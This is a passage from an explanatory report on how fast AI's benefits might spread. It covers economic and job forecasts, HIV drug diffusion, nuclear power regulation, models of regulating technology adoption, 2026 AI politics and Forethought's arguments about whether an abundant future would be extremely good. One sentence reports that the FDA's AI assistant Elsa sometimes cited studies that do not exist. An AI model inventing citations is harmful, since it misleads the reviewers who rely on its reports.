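| Share of wealth owned by the richest tenth of households | 71% | 75% | 80% |
| Median household income, adjusted for inflation | $80,610 | $93,175 | $100,000 |

The economists expect the median household to gain from rapid progress, but much less than the economy as a whole. In their forecast for rapid progress, GDP in 2050 is 25 percent higher than in their overall forecast, while median income is 7 percent higher. Their other figures imply that average pay per worker would be about 19 percent higher, though this is a rough calculation because it combines medians from separate questions. The median household would gain less than that, presumably because fewer people would be working and high earners would get most of the raises.

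Wealth would be even more unequal. The poorer 90 percent of households would own 20 percent of all wealth instead of 25 percent. If total wealth grows in line with GDP, it would be a quarter larger, so their smaller share would be worth the same amount and all the extra wealth would go to the richest tenth. However, the forecasters with an excellent record expected the top tenth to own only 75 percent even with rapid progress, about the same as in their overall forecast.

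According to the Institute, AI accounts for roughly half of the fall in the share of people working or looking for work, or the equivalent of about 10 million jobs. The economists were very unsure what the share of people working or looking for work would be in 2050, with an 80 percent range of 45.5 to 61 percent.

Rapid progress would produce enough money to compensate the people who lose out. It would add $11 trillion to yearly GDP by 2050. Paying each of America's roughly 270 million adults $1,000 a month would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, less than a third as much. A forecast that the typical person will share fully in the gains therefore depends partly on assumptions about taxes.

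### White-collar and call-centre jobs in 2026

The United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if the trend of 2005 to 2019 had continued, according to a November report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, two research and policy groups. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The shortfall arose because firms hired fewer people, not because they laid workers off.

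The report lists high interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes. The timing supports these explanations, because in September 2023, five months after the decline began, fewer than 4 percent of American firms were using AI to produce goods or services. The size of the gap also depends on the trend it is measured against. If white-collar jobs would have grown about 0.7 percentage points a year more slowly after 2019 anyway, there is no gap.

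Smith (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, reports the latest results from Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen's Stanford study of payroll records. They found no widespread loss of jobs. But by June 2026, employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 percent lower, relative to earlier trends, than among people of the same age in less exposed occupations. A year earlier the gap was 15 percent.

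This does not mean that 19 percent of young workers lost their jobs to AI. *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”* (冷眸, 2026) lists the researchers' own reservations. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and part of it began before generative AI was in wide use. A Danish study found a similar decline among young workers, but it was no larger at firms that had adopted AI, which weakens the case that AI caused it.

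*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in unemployment in the summer of 2026, even after counting graduates who wanted a job but had stopped looking. Both results can be true, because a graduate who can't get an office job and works in a café counts as employed, although she has lost the start of a career.

The workers at greatest risk may already be badly paid. *Workforce in motion*, a McKinsey report (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), estimates that about 11 million Americans may have to leave shrinking occupations over the next decade. More than 70 percent of the shrinking employment is in the lower two fifths of the pay scale, and only about one worker in seven could move to a growing occupation with little or no retraining.

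Call centres matter for poorer countries because they have given many young people and women a first office job. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) reports that worldwide call-centre employment is 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. In the middle-income countries covered, half of the workers who left call centres took other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. Only about 11 percent moved into better-paid work in technical support, customer success or software and data.

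In the Philippines, however, contact centres and similar firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). Rogelberg, in *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, also says overseas call-centre employment is still growing fast. The decline began in rich countries, so companies may have moved work to cheaper places while they automated some of it. The Philippine figures also end in 2025, and the steepest drop in Revelio's data came in the latest quarter.

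None of these totals can show how AI affected hiring, because nobody knows how many people the firms would have hired without it. A better test would compare similar firms in the same business before and after some of them adopted AI, and follow the people they turned away as well as those they employed.

### What Amodei expects for poor countries

Income per person is about $2,000 a year in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States. Amodei wrote in 2024 that it would be "a terrible moral failure" if AI enriched countries like the United States and did little for poorer ones. He was less confident about preventing this than about curing diseases, because corruption, weak institutions and people's distrust of new treatments are harder to solve with intelligence. He also worried that automation would make it harder for countries to grow rich through industry, as several in East Asia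 did.

In his "dream scenario" of 20 percent annual growth, better economic decisions made with AI's help would add 10 points, about what the fastest East Asian economies achieved. The spread of new technology would add the other 10. He calculated that this would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per person in five to ten years. That is slightly too optimistic because the region's population grows by about 2.5 percent a year. Income per person would therefore grow by about 17 percent a year and take roughly twelve years to reach China's $13,000. If the economy grew at the East Asian rate of 10 percent, it would take about 26 years.

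Amodei has since sounded more confident. At the 2026 AI Impact Summit in India, he said that AI's benefits were more pronounced in the Global South than anywhere else, according to Outlook Business' *Benefits of AI to Be Bigger for Global South, India* (2026).

He also worried that people who make the worst decisions might refuse AI that could help them decide better, and so fall further and further behind. He thought it would be wrong to force anyone to use it, but expected the problem to fade because most people eventually adopt useful technology when they can choose for themselves. He thought collective political decisions, like those against nuclear power, hold technology back more than individual refusals do.

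### How long HIV drugs took to reach poor countries

HIV drugs are a good test of Amodei's guess that about half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years. Combination treatment with saquinavir and similar drugs cut American HIV deaths almost immediately in 1996. In low- and middle-income countries, about 7 percent of people who needed treatment were getting it at the end of 2003, and 28 percent at the end of 2006. The share passed half in about 2011, fifteen years after the drugs were approved. The World Health Organization later widened its definition of need to include everyone with HIV, and by that standard the world didn't reach half until 2016.

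The first obstacle to HIV treatment was the price, more than $10,000 per patient a year. In 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered a generic version for about $350 a year, but even that was more than many African governments spent on a person's health in a decade. Treatment spread widely only after the Global Fund and the American programme PEPFAR began paying for it. Countries also needed clinics, tests and trained staff, because patients take the drugs for life.

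In South Africa, the government's refusal also delayed treatment. President Thabo Mbeki questioned whether HIV causes AIDS, and Harvard researchers estimated that the delay caused more than 330,000 deaths. The case supports Amodei's point about political decisions, but it also shows that people who want a treatment may not be free to choose it.

Amodei's forecast covers five to ten years. If discovery and trials took four of those years, as in the fast case for a cancer drug, at most six would remain for delivery, far fewer than the HIV drugs needed. Amodei points out that a single-dose vaccine could spread much faster than a daily pill. Donors and companies have also learned from the delay with HIV drugs. Lenacapavir, an injection that prevents HIV for six months, reached Zambia and Eswatini in November 2025, five months after American approval. Generic makers have promised it for about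 $40 a year from 2027. But the first supplies were meant for only about two million people over three years.

### AI in Kenyan clinics and businesses

AI advice could reach poor countries sooner than new drugs. In early 2025, OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs low-cost clinics in Nairobi, tested a tool that checks a clinician's notes during a visit and warns of possible mistakes. The trial covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, and a randomly chosen group of clinicians had the tool. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found that clinicians with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors than those without it.

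The AI did not clearly improve patients' recovery. In the group with AI, 3.8 percent said they were not feeling better afterwards, compared with 4.3 percent in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Most people who visit such a clinic get better anyway, so a trial would need far more patients, or sicker ones, to show a benefit. Penda also had computers, digital records and managers who coached staff to act on the AI's warnings, which many rural clinics lack.

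Access alone may widen the gap between people who are doing well and people who are struggling. In one experiment, researchers gave Kenyan small-business owners an AI adviser on WhatsApp. On average, it made no difference to their results. Owners who were already doing well improved by 15 to 20 percent, while those who were doing badly did about 10 percent worse, apparently because they asked for help with harder problems. In American customer support, however, the least experienced workers gained most. Support agents all do similar work, so the AI can pass on what the best of them do, whereas a struggling business may need money or customers more than advice.

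### Whether cheap and open models make wide access likely

Some developers publish *open-weight models*, which anyone can download, run and adapt. Optimists expect these to spread as mobile phones did in Africa, which Amodei notes happened through markets, without charity. A health ministry could adapt such a model to local languages, and no foreign company could cut off its access. Competition from free models also makes it harder for AI companies to charge high prices, so more of the gains go to users rather than owners. The price of answers as good as the first ChatGPT's fell about 280-fold between late 2022 and late 2024.

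Sceptics reply that a free model still needs expensive computers to run on, and that companies may keep their best models to themselves. Only about a quarter of people in low-income countries were online in 2025, and some 600 million Africans have no electricity at home. Thousands of patients could share one connection at a clinic, but the clinic would still need funding.

The optimists have the better case when a person lacks only advice. A student with a phone can learn algebra from a cheap model, and a farmer can find out which pest is eating her maize. But in medicine, advice is often the cheapest part of treatment. If a model costs $1 per million tokens (word fragments), a long consultation of 10,000 tokens costs one cent. Making that consultation free would not help a patient who can't afford the recommended medicine.

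## How to allow for the response of governments and the public

Governments strongly influenced who got HIV drugs and when, and they will have the same power over whatever AI produces. They can speed up a product by paying for it, block it by banning it or withholding a permit, or redirect companies' efforts, for instance by rewarding them for developing a malaria vaccine rather than a wrinkle cream. Cunningham and colleagues point out that politics and regulation could substantially slow the use of AI even if its progress became self-sustaining.

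### Why nuclear power stalled

Amodei gives nuclear power as one example of a good technology that regulation or misplaced fear has held back. The technology worked. American reactors still produced about a fifth of the country's electricity in 2019, with very little air pollution. Yet democracies, which had built most of the world's reactors, have started building hardly any since the mid-1980s.

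Fear is one explanation. In April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, melted down and exploded. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), public approval of nuclear energy then dropped sharply and in many places never recovered. Italians voted against nuclear energy in a 1987 referendum, which led the country to close its plants and prohibit new ones.

Other industries made use of the fear of nuclear power. *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) found that American fossil-fuel companies gave more money to politicians after Chernobyl, and that members of Congress who received it then voted against nuclear power more often. Before the accident, such donations had made no difference to these votes. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by mining unions became much more likely to speak against nuclear energy, though they spoke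 no more than other members about other public safety issues.

Reason's *Nuclear Energy Prevents Air Pollution and Saves Lives* quotes an estimate by Makarin and colleagues that the world has 389 fewer nuclear plants because of Chernobyl. They estimate that people lost about 318 million years of life to air pollution from the coal and gas plants used instead. The economists warn against taking this number literally, and they could not estimate how many accidents the missing plants would have had. But they found that democracies kept old reactors running past their planned retirement and that old reactors have more accidents, so the fear of accidents may have made some accidents more likely.

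The other explanation is that nuclear power was expensive and sometimes dangerous. Chernobyl's clean-up took more than 500,000 people and cost about $68 billion. American costs had also been rising since well before the accident. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues calculated in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2020) that the cost of a plant more than doubled each time the country doubled its nuclear capacity. Plants begun after 1970 cost on average 3.4 times their original estimates. These rising costs make the figure of 389 missing plants less reliable, because it assumes that construction would have continued on its earlier trend, when some utilities would have stopped ordering reactors anyway.

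Regulation caused some of the rise in costs, but it is hard to say how much. Eash-Gates and colleagues studied the containment building, the thick shell that keeps radioactive material in during an accident. Its cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attribute about 30 percent of the increase to safety inspections and checks that interrupted the work, another 30 percent to design changes, and most of the rest to workers getting less done for other reasons. In one survey, skilled workers were idle or unproductive for 75 percent of their scheduled hours, mainly because managers had not got tools, materials and crews to where they were needed.

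Some of the rules were also responses to real failures. The Cato Institute's *would carbon tax rejuvenate nuclear energy* cites a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, which burned through a room full of cables. Cato, a think tank that usually opposes regulation, concludes that nobody knows whether the added rules were worth their cost. Changing the rules during construction was more clearly wasteful, because builders had to tear out finished work and redo it.

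China's experience suggests that the rise in nuclear construction costs was avoidable. *Can China break the ‘cost curse’ of nuclear power?* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that these costs rose about tenfold in the United States between the 1960s and the 2000s. In China, they had halved by the early 2000s and have stayed roughly level since. Chinese reactors take five to six years to build, about half as long as American or French ones. Liu and colleagues credit stable rules, cheap state loans and parts made in China. Outsiders have not been able to check most of the Chinese cost figures, but China has built the reactors and is on course to have more nuclear capacity than any other country by 2030.

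The two explanations are hard to separate because fear led to new rules, new rules raised costs, and high costs gave politicians another reason to say no. Amodei is probably right that democracies gave up too much, but fear alone does not explain it. For a forecast about AI, the speed of the reaction matters as much as whether it was justified. One accident in one country changed policy in dozens of others for decades. A forecast of great benefits from AI by 2036 should therefore include the chance of a disaster that turns voters against AI, even one that kills far fewer people than AI-designed drugs would save.

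AI would be harder to stop than nuclear reactors in one respect, because anyone can download an open-weight model. But new drugs, hospitals and data centres all need official approval, so the most valuable uses of AI are also among the easiest to block.

### The economic case for going slowly

A government may also have good reason to hold a technology back for a while. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one, such as AI. The new technology improves faster but may prove disastrous, for instance by causing mass unemployment or flooding a democracy with disinformation. If that happens, some sectors cannot switch back. Waiting provides information, because each year without a disaster makes one less likely.

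A sector should adopt AI once:

this year's gain > μ × λ × η × the loss if it gets stuck

Here μ is the current chance that AI is the disastrous kind, λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster would strike if it is, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman's example starts with μ = 0.2, λ = 0.05 and η = 0.5, which multiply to 0.005. A sector should therefore wait unless this year's gain is more than 0.5 percent of everything it would lose by being unable to switch back. After twenty years without a disaster, μ has fallen to about 0.08, and the threshold is less than half as high.

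In the example, the old technology improves by 2 percent a year and a disaster does one to five times as much damage as the sector's whole output. The table shows the share of sectors that, by the paper's formula, should be using AI if no disaster has happened.

| Years since AI arrived | AI improves by 2.6% a year | AI improves by 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | under 1% |
| 20 | 3% | 5% |
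| 30 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 100% | 100% |

Acemoglu and Lensman argue that society should take longer to adopt a technology that improves faster. A more capable AI does more damage if it goes wrong, and when most of the benefits lie far in the future anyway, a few years' delay sacrifices relatively little of them. The opposite holds if the possible damage is small compared with what AI produces.

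Taken literally, the table implies that almost nobody should use AI in its first ten years. That conclusion depends heavily on the assumed numbers. In the example, AI starts out no better than the old technology, so using it brings no gain at first. If it started out 50 percent more productive and improved by 2.6 percent a year, every sector should be using it in just under 30 years instead of just over 40. If only one sector in twenty would get stuck instead of one in two, the wait would shrink to about 15 years. With both changes, every sector should adopt AI immediately. The model also cannot handle explosive growth, because it works only if AI improves more slowly than the 4 percent annual rate at which people discount the future.

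The model's rule is therefore more useful than its forty-year figure. The rule is to be patient where a mistake would be large and permanent, and to wait very little elsewhere. Doctors can stop prescribing a drug within days, but a school system can't quickly undo the harm of letting a generation grow up without learning to write. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest a "regulatory sandbox", in which low-risk sectors may use AI freely while the most dangerous ones have to wait until a set date. Left alone, companies would move too fast, because they don't pay for all the harm they cause.

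Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the dangers simply by waiting. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, replies that many harms appear only when people use the technology, which can reverse their conclusion. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, but there is a 30 percent chance that it also does damage of 4 in each. Using it in the first period has an expected value of 1 − 0.3 × 4, or −0.2, so a cautious government would reject it. But using it also shows people whether it is harmful. They stop if it is, and otherwise gain another 1 in the second period, which adds 0.7 on average. The expected total is +0.5, so they should start at once. If they could never stop, using it fully from the start would lose an average of 0.4 over the two periods, and they would do better not to begin.

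People probably learn in both ways, and companies often know more about a technology than the government does. For that situation, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, propose a cap on how far a company may scale up a technology in a given period, which the regulator raises or lowers as evidence comes in. The regulator sets the cap at the speed it would choose if it ran the technology itself, using only the information it has.

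They prove that no other rule guarantees society a better result in the worst case than the adjustable limit does, whatever the company knows and however little it cares about harm to others. The idea behind the proof is that the company in the model always cares less about the harm than society does. So if it chooses to stay below the limit, it must have learned something worrying, and society should be glad it slowed down. Of the rules with this guarantee, the adjustable limit is also the only one the regulator will never later want to abandon.

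The theorem does not determine how high the limit should be, and Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set it and how to enforce it. They also think the best-known demand for a pause came too early. In a 2023 open letter, the Future of Life Institute called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Developers carried on, and Koh and Sanguanmoo judge that people have since learned a great deal from more powerful systems without those systems causing significant harm. Their model does allow for another reason to go slowly, which is to give researchers and lawmakers time to build safeguards.

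### What delay costs

Cancer kills almost ten million people a year. If AI led to a treatment that prevented a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean nearly a million more deaths. Nobody would connect most of these deaths to the delay, because the patients would not know about the drug they might have had. Regulators therefore tend to get far more blame for approving a dangerous product than for delaying a good one. Nuclear power had the same problem. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* cites an estimate that replacing all American reactors with coal plants in 2005 would have caused thousands of extra deaths a year, yet people worry more about radiation than about smoke.

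Delay has also saved people. In 1960 a company asked the FDA to approve thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. The reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for more evidence of its safety. By the time doctors discovered in late 1961 that the drug caused severe birth defects, it had harmed thousands of babies in other countries but very few in the United States. As thalidomide shows, a product can do permanent harm even when it is easy to withdraw.

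In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei wants governments to regulate AI itself more, but for the products that people develop with it, he worries more that regulators will slow progress than that they will miss dangers. He says drugs usually take seven to eight years to get from the first trial to approval, and he fears that a flood of new ones will "jam or overload" the system.

He has a point about the flood of applications. Suppose an agency can review 100 applications a year and receives exactly that many. If AI doubles the number of applications and the agency hires no more reviewers, 500 applications will be waiting after five years. The next company to apply will then wait five years before a reviewer opens its file, so faster research will have slowed approval. But governments can fix this problem by hiring more reviewers, which costs very little compared with developing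 the drugs.

### How approval and diffusion combine

Research, approval and diffusion all use up the same ten years. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows what follows. Suppose a product takes *R* years to develop and *A* years to approve, and then spreads evenly until everyone has it *D* years later. By the end of the decade, the first users have had it for *t* = 10 − *R* − *A* years. The average benefit, counted in years of use per person, is:

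*t* − *D*/2 if *t* is greater than *D*

*t*²/(2*D*) if it is not

In the first case everyone gets the product in time, after an average wait of *D*/2. In the second, only a share *t*/*D* of people get it, and they have it for *t*/2 years on average.

| Approval (*A*) | Spread (*D*) | Benefit if research takes 2 years | Benefit if research is instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5 years | 4.5 years | 6.5 years |
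| 1 year | 20 years | 1.2 years | 2.0 years |
| 6 years | 5 years | 0.4 years | 1.6 years |
| 6 years | 20 years | 0.1 years | 0.4 years |

If approval and diffusion are both slow, the average person gets about five weeks (0.1 years) of benefit in the whole decade. Instant research raises this to only 0.4 years. Cutting approval to one year instead raises it to 1.2 years, and also cutting diffusion to five years raises it to 4.5. A year saved in research is worth as much as a year saved in approval, but research takes only two years, so no more than two can be saved there. The twenty-year diffusion time matches Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that diffusion will take decades. If they are right, most of the benefit will come in later decades even if approval is quick.

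Short approval would also let some harmful products through. Suppose a six-year approval catches all of them, a one-year approval catches none, and a harmful product does ten times as much harm per year of use as a good one does good. With a five-year spread, if nobody notices the harm before the decade ends, quick approval is still better as long as fewer than about 8 percent of products are harmful. If doctors notice the harm and stop using the product within a year, quick approval is better even if 80 percent are harmful. Careful monitoring after approval can therefore replace a lot of testing beforehand, as Gans's argument suggests. Monitoring does not help with harm that takes fifteen years to appear, but a six-year approval would probably miss that too.

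### The political response in 2026

The public response to AI grew much stronger in 2026. In the American midterm elections in November, Democrats won control of both houses of Congress from January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), reports that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres. It expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) is more cautious about how much AI mattered to voters, because it seems to have decided few races. But campaign groups funded by the AI industry did badly, while groups that want stricter safety rules did well. Transformer thinks strong AI legislation has become much more likely, though President Trump would still have to sign it.

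The effect on medicine and other beneficial uses depends on what Congress passes. Limits on chatbots for children would hardly affect cancer research. Amodei's proposal would affect every use a little. He wants outside experts to test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that makes the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed. If testing took three months, the benefit in the fastest case above would fall from 4.5 to 4.25 years. That is a small loss if the tests prevent an AI Chernobyl. A long ban on new models would reduce the benefit much more.

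Laws to protect jobs could also slow the benefits. Amodei suggests tax breaks for companies that avoid layoffs, and accepts that these would make the economy less efficient. Such a law is meant to slow automation, so it would lengthen *D* in offices and factories. But it might still speed up AI overall if it kept frightened workers from voting for harsher laws.

Opposition to data centres, which has already helped to stop some American projects, is the least selective of these responses. When a town turns down a data centre, all uses of AI, including drug research, have less computing power to share unless the company builds somewhere else. Amodei thinks much of the hostility is really about jobs and the economy, and that AI companies should pay for any rise in electricity prices. If he is right about the cause, cheaper electricity alone will not end the opposition.

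International responses have so far been weaker. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026), they promised to share warnings about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Paris Call will therefore delay very little. Its shared warnings could even protect beneficial uses if they help companies prevent repeat accidents.

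Two weeks later the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI's risks, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (November 2026). His appeal is not binding. If countries did agree on a framework, it could set common tests so that developers didn't have to repeat them in every country. But it could also delay a useful model for years if it required every government's consent.

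None of these responses alone would speed up drug approval. Amodei hopes that public worry will push governments to act faster than usual on both drug approval and safety. But worried voters are more likely to demand protection from AI than quicker access to its products, so a forecaster should not count on faster action on both.

### Whether AI could improve institutions

Amodei compares governments to Treebeard, the slow-talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. AI might help them speed up by checking applications, drafting rules, answering citizens' questions and finding where opponents agree. If it did this well, *A* and *D* would shrink along with *R*, and the optimistic forecast would be much easier to believe.

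The evidence that AI speeds up government work is thin so far. In May 2025 the FDA said that review tasks that used to take one of its scientists three days took minutes with AI. The following month it gave all its staff an AI assistant called Elsa, but in July employees told CNN that Elsa sometimes cited studies that do not exist. In a British government trial of Microsoft's assistant Copilot, 20,000 civil servants reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. But the Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own use of Copilot and found no solid evidence that the time saved had made staff more productive.

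There is better evidence that AI can help people agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, asked small groups in Britain for their opinions on divisive political questions. An AI model then wrote a statement meant to win the whole group's support and revised it in response to their criticism. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, a real but small advantage, and the groups were less divided afterwards. But the participants had no money or power at stake, unlike a coal company or a mining union in the fight over nuclear power.

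AI can also make institutions slower. In 2025 the National Institutes of Health, which pays for much of America's medical research, limited each scientist to six grant applications a year. Some had been submitting large numbers, possibly written with AI, and one had submitted more than 40 in a single round. An agency that uses AI to review applications faster won't save time if applicants use AI to increase the number of applications even more.

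Even a small improvement could matter, though. Suppose one of the six years of approval in the table is paperwork, and AI eliminates it. With a five-year spread, the benefit within the decade rises from 0.4 to 0.9 years. To check whether this is happening, an observer could compare how long agencies take to reach a decision before and after they adopt AI, and how often they later withdraw a product they approved. If decisions come sooner and withdrawals do not rise, a forecaster can justify assuming a smaller *A*. Minutes saved per employee are not enough evidence for this.

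## How to test whether abundance would make the world extremely good

Suppose agencies approve good products quickly, AI spreads, poor countries get their share of the gains and nothing catastrophic happens. By 2040, say, doctors can cure most diseases and nobody has to be poor. Nearly everyone would be better off than today. Whether this world would also be extremely good depends on how much better it could have been, and moral views differ on that by factors of thousands or more.

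Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) makes the most detailed case that wealth would not be enough. It measures futures against the *best feasible future*, one that goes better than 99.99 percent of the futures humanity might get. A *eutopia* has at least 90 percent of that future's value, and a *mostly-great future* has at least half. Forethought argues that only a narrow range of futures would be even mostly great, and that humanity is unlikely to reach one unless some people deliberately try to.

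### How one mistake could spoil a rich world

People are far richer and healthier than they were a few centuries ago, but they also keep tens of billions of animals a year in miserable conditions. Forethought thinks this suffering may offset most or all of the gains in human wellbeing, so the world may be no better overall than it was then.

Farmers keep about 30 billion land animals at any one time, nearly four for every person. By a rough calculation, their suffering would cancel the human gains if the average farm animal's life were bad by a little over a quarter of the average person's gain. Counting farmed fish would lower that figure. Nobody can measure a chicken's suffering on a human scale, so the claim could easily be wrong, and people who think animals don't matter morally will reject it. But most of them will see some other disaster in today's world, such as the millions of children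 who die each year of easily preventable diseases.

Wealth did not end these wrongs, and factory farming grew along with it. Forethought similarly attributes slavery and the subjugation of women to people's moral beliefs rather than to a lack of resources.

Next, Forethought imagines a future without any obvious wrong. In "common-sense utopia", a hundred billion people live wonderfully happy lives and do almost anything they like as long as they don't harm others. There is no war, nature has recovered, and animals and digital beings hardly suffer. Even this world could lack most of the value it might have had, depending on the answers to some hard questions:

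- **How many people should there be?** If every additional happy life makes the world better, a hundred billion people are a tiny fraction of what the galaxies could support. On other views, a vast population of barely happy people would be the mistake.
- **What do people owe to digital minds?** If conscious software exists and its owners treat it as they treat software today, most of the beings in the world could live much worse than necessary. If digital minds get the vote and copy themselves, they could soon outvote all humans.
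- **What makes a life go well?** A civilisation might fill itself with machines that feel bliss but never learn anything or love anyone. If only feelings matter, a world of friendship and achievement would waste resources that could have produced more bliss.
- **Who gets the resources of space?** The first settlers could claim nearly everything that anyone will ever be able to reach, and use it badly.

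Wealth does not settle these questions, and people might never notice if they got one wrong. People who are never born cannot complain, and engineers could design a digital servant to enjoy its servitude.

The list shows only that almost any choice is wrong according to some moral view. These views contradict one another, so they can't all be right. The argument works only if the correct view is demanding on at least one of these questions and people are likely to get that question wrong.

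### Why value might behave like a product

Forethought suggests that the value of a future may be the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and variety. Suppose there are five factors, each scored from 0 to 1. If four score 1 and the fifth scores 0.1, the average is 0.82 but the product is 0.1. If all five score 0.8, the product is about 0.33.

In Forethought's toy model, each factor takes a random value between 0 and 1, independently of the others. The average future is then worth about 0.03, and a future better than three quarters of the others is worth only 0.034. The table compares this model with two variants.

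| How the five factors combine | Value of the average future | Share of futures that are mostly great |
|---|---|---|
| Product, factors independent | 0.03 | 0.6% |
| Product, all factors rise and fall together | 0.17 | 13% |
| Average, factors independent | 0.50 | 62% |

The conclusion depends heavily on whether the factors multiply. Forethought compares them to the things that make a person's life go well. Someone with good friends, money and an interesting job may still be miserable because of severe depression. Multiplying also seems right for consciousness, since comfort is worth nothing if nobody is conscious to feel it. It seems less right for variety. It is hard to believe that a world of happy, free people would be nearly worthless just because they were all alike.

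The factors are probably not independent either. A society wise enough to treat digital minds well is more likely to be careful about space, which moves the result towards the second row. Mostly-great futures are still a small minority. But in all three rows, nobody is aiming for a good result.

### When people might converge on better values

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) examines whether people could reach an extremely good future by aiming for it, even if very few possible futures are that good. It compares this to building aeroplanes, which are common because engineers want them to fly, even though very few ways of shaping metal produce something that flies. For this to work with the future, most people with power would have to discover what is good and want to bring it about.

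There are reasons for hope. People already agree that health, prosperity and freedom are good. Many moral disputes are disagreements about facts, which AI could help settle. Very rich people can afford to be generous, because another house adds little to their lives.

Forethought doubts that any of this will be enough. Health and money are useful for almost every purpose, so agreement about them is weak evidence of what people would want once they had plenty of both. Similarly, two people who each walk ten metres from the same spot will still be close together, but they may be far apart after a hundred miles. As for generosity, the world's billionaires give far less than they could. They own about $16 trillion, so at a 5 percent return they could give away $800 billion a year without getting poorer, but they give about $50 billion, or 6 percent of that.

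AI advice may not help much if people choose their advisers the way politicians do, by picking those who share their outlook. Past moral progress is not a reliable guide, because it often came from oppressed people who campaigned for their own rights, which animals such as chickens can't do.

Convergence therefore works only if most moral disagreement comes from mistakes about facts or logic, and if people act on what they learn. Researchers could partly test both conditions by giving people with opposite views the same excellent AI adviser for years, then checking whether they agree more and spend their money differently. The British discussion groups with an AI mediator ended up less divided, but agreeing on a statement didn't require participants to give anything up.

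### When trade between values works

People who never agree may still be able to make a deal. Ord's *Moral Trade* describes exchanges that both sides think make the world better, which are possible because their moral views differ. For example, one person might agree to recycle if another stops littering.

Such deals could be enormous if they included the resources of space. Suppose most people want common-sense utopia, while a small group wants as much happiness as possible, wherever it is. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave the roughly 20 billion other reachable galaxies to the small group, and each side would get almost everything it wanted.

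This deal works because one side is easy to satisfy. If both sides always want more, and want different things, every galaxy one side gains is a loss to the other. Similar values don't necessarily help. Two people who each care most about worshipping a different god may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

Another kind of deal works even when everybody always wants more. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get* (2026) describes a case in which a million people each own a galaxy. Each can use it for a private project that nobody else cares about, or for flourishing civilisations, which everyone values a thousandth as much as their own project. Acting alone, they all choose the private project. If they all agree to build the civilisations, each gets a million galaxies of something worth a thousandth as much, which is a thousand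 times better than acting alone. With only a hundred owners, the same deal would give each of them a tenth of the value of their private project, so they would refuse it.

Power therefore has to be widely spread for the deal to work. The deal also needs a way to stop cheating, because each owner would do best by breaking the agreement while everyone else kept it. Governments solve this problem today with taxes, and Forethought found it surprisingly hard to design a voluntary substitute, even assuming superintelligent help. The deal could also fail if people give a fixed share of their wealth to shared causes regardless of how much good the money does, as they roughly do now.

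Threats endanger every kind of deal. For example, someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to torture them unless an animal lover pays. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* adds that abundance makes cooperation attractive only if people care more about how much they have than about having more than others. Status stays scarce however rich everyone gets. The paper also warns of a last scramble for power before abundance arrives.

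William MacAskill, who leads much of this work, once thought that a future in which humanity survives would achieve less than 1 percent of its possible value on average. The arguments for convergence and trade raised his estimate to between 5 and 10 percent. These figures are personal judgements, since nobody can calculate them, but they show that even a leading pessimist about easy eutopia takes those arguments seriously.

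### Better than today or near the best possible

In one of Forethought's illustrations, common-sense utopia scores 0.8 on a moral view that sets an upper limit on how good a future can be, but 0.0001 on a view with no limit, where twice as many good lives are always twice as good. On the second view, a civilisation that filled the whole Milky Way would have about one 20-billionth of the possible value.

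Someone unsure which view is right could average the two. If *c* is the weight given to the view without a limit, then:

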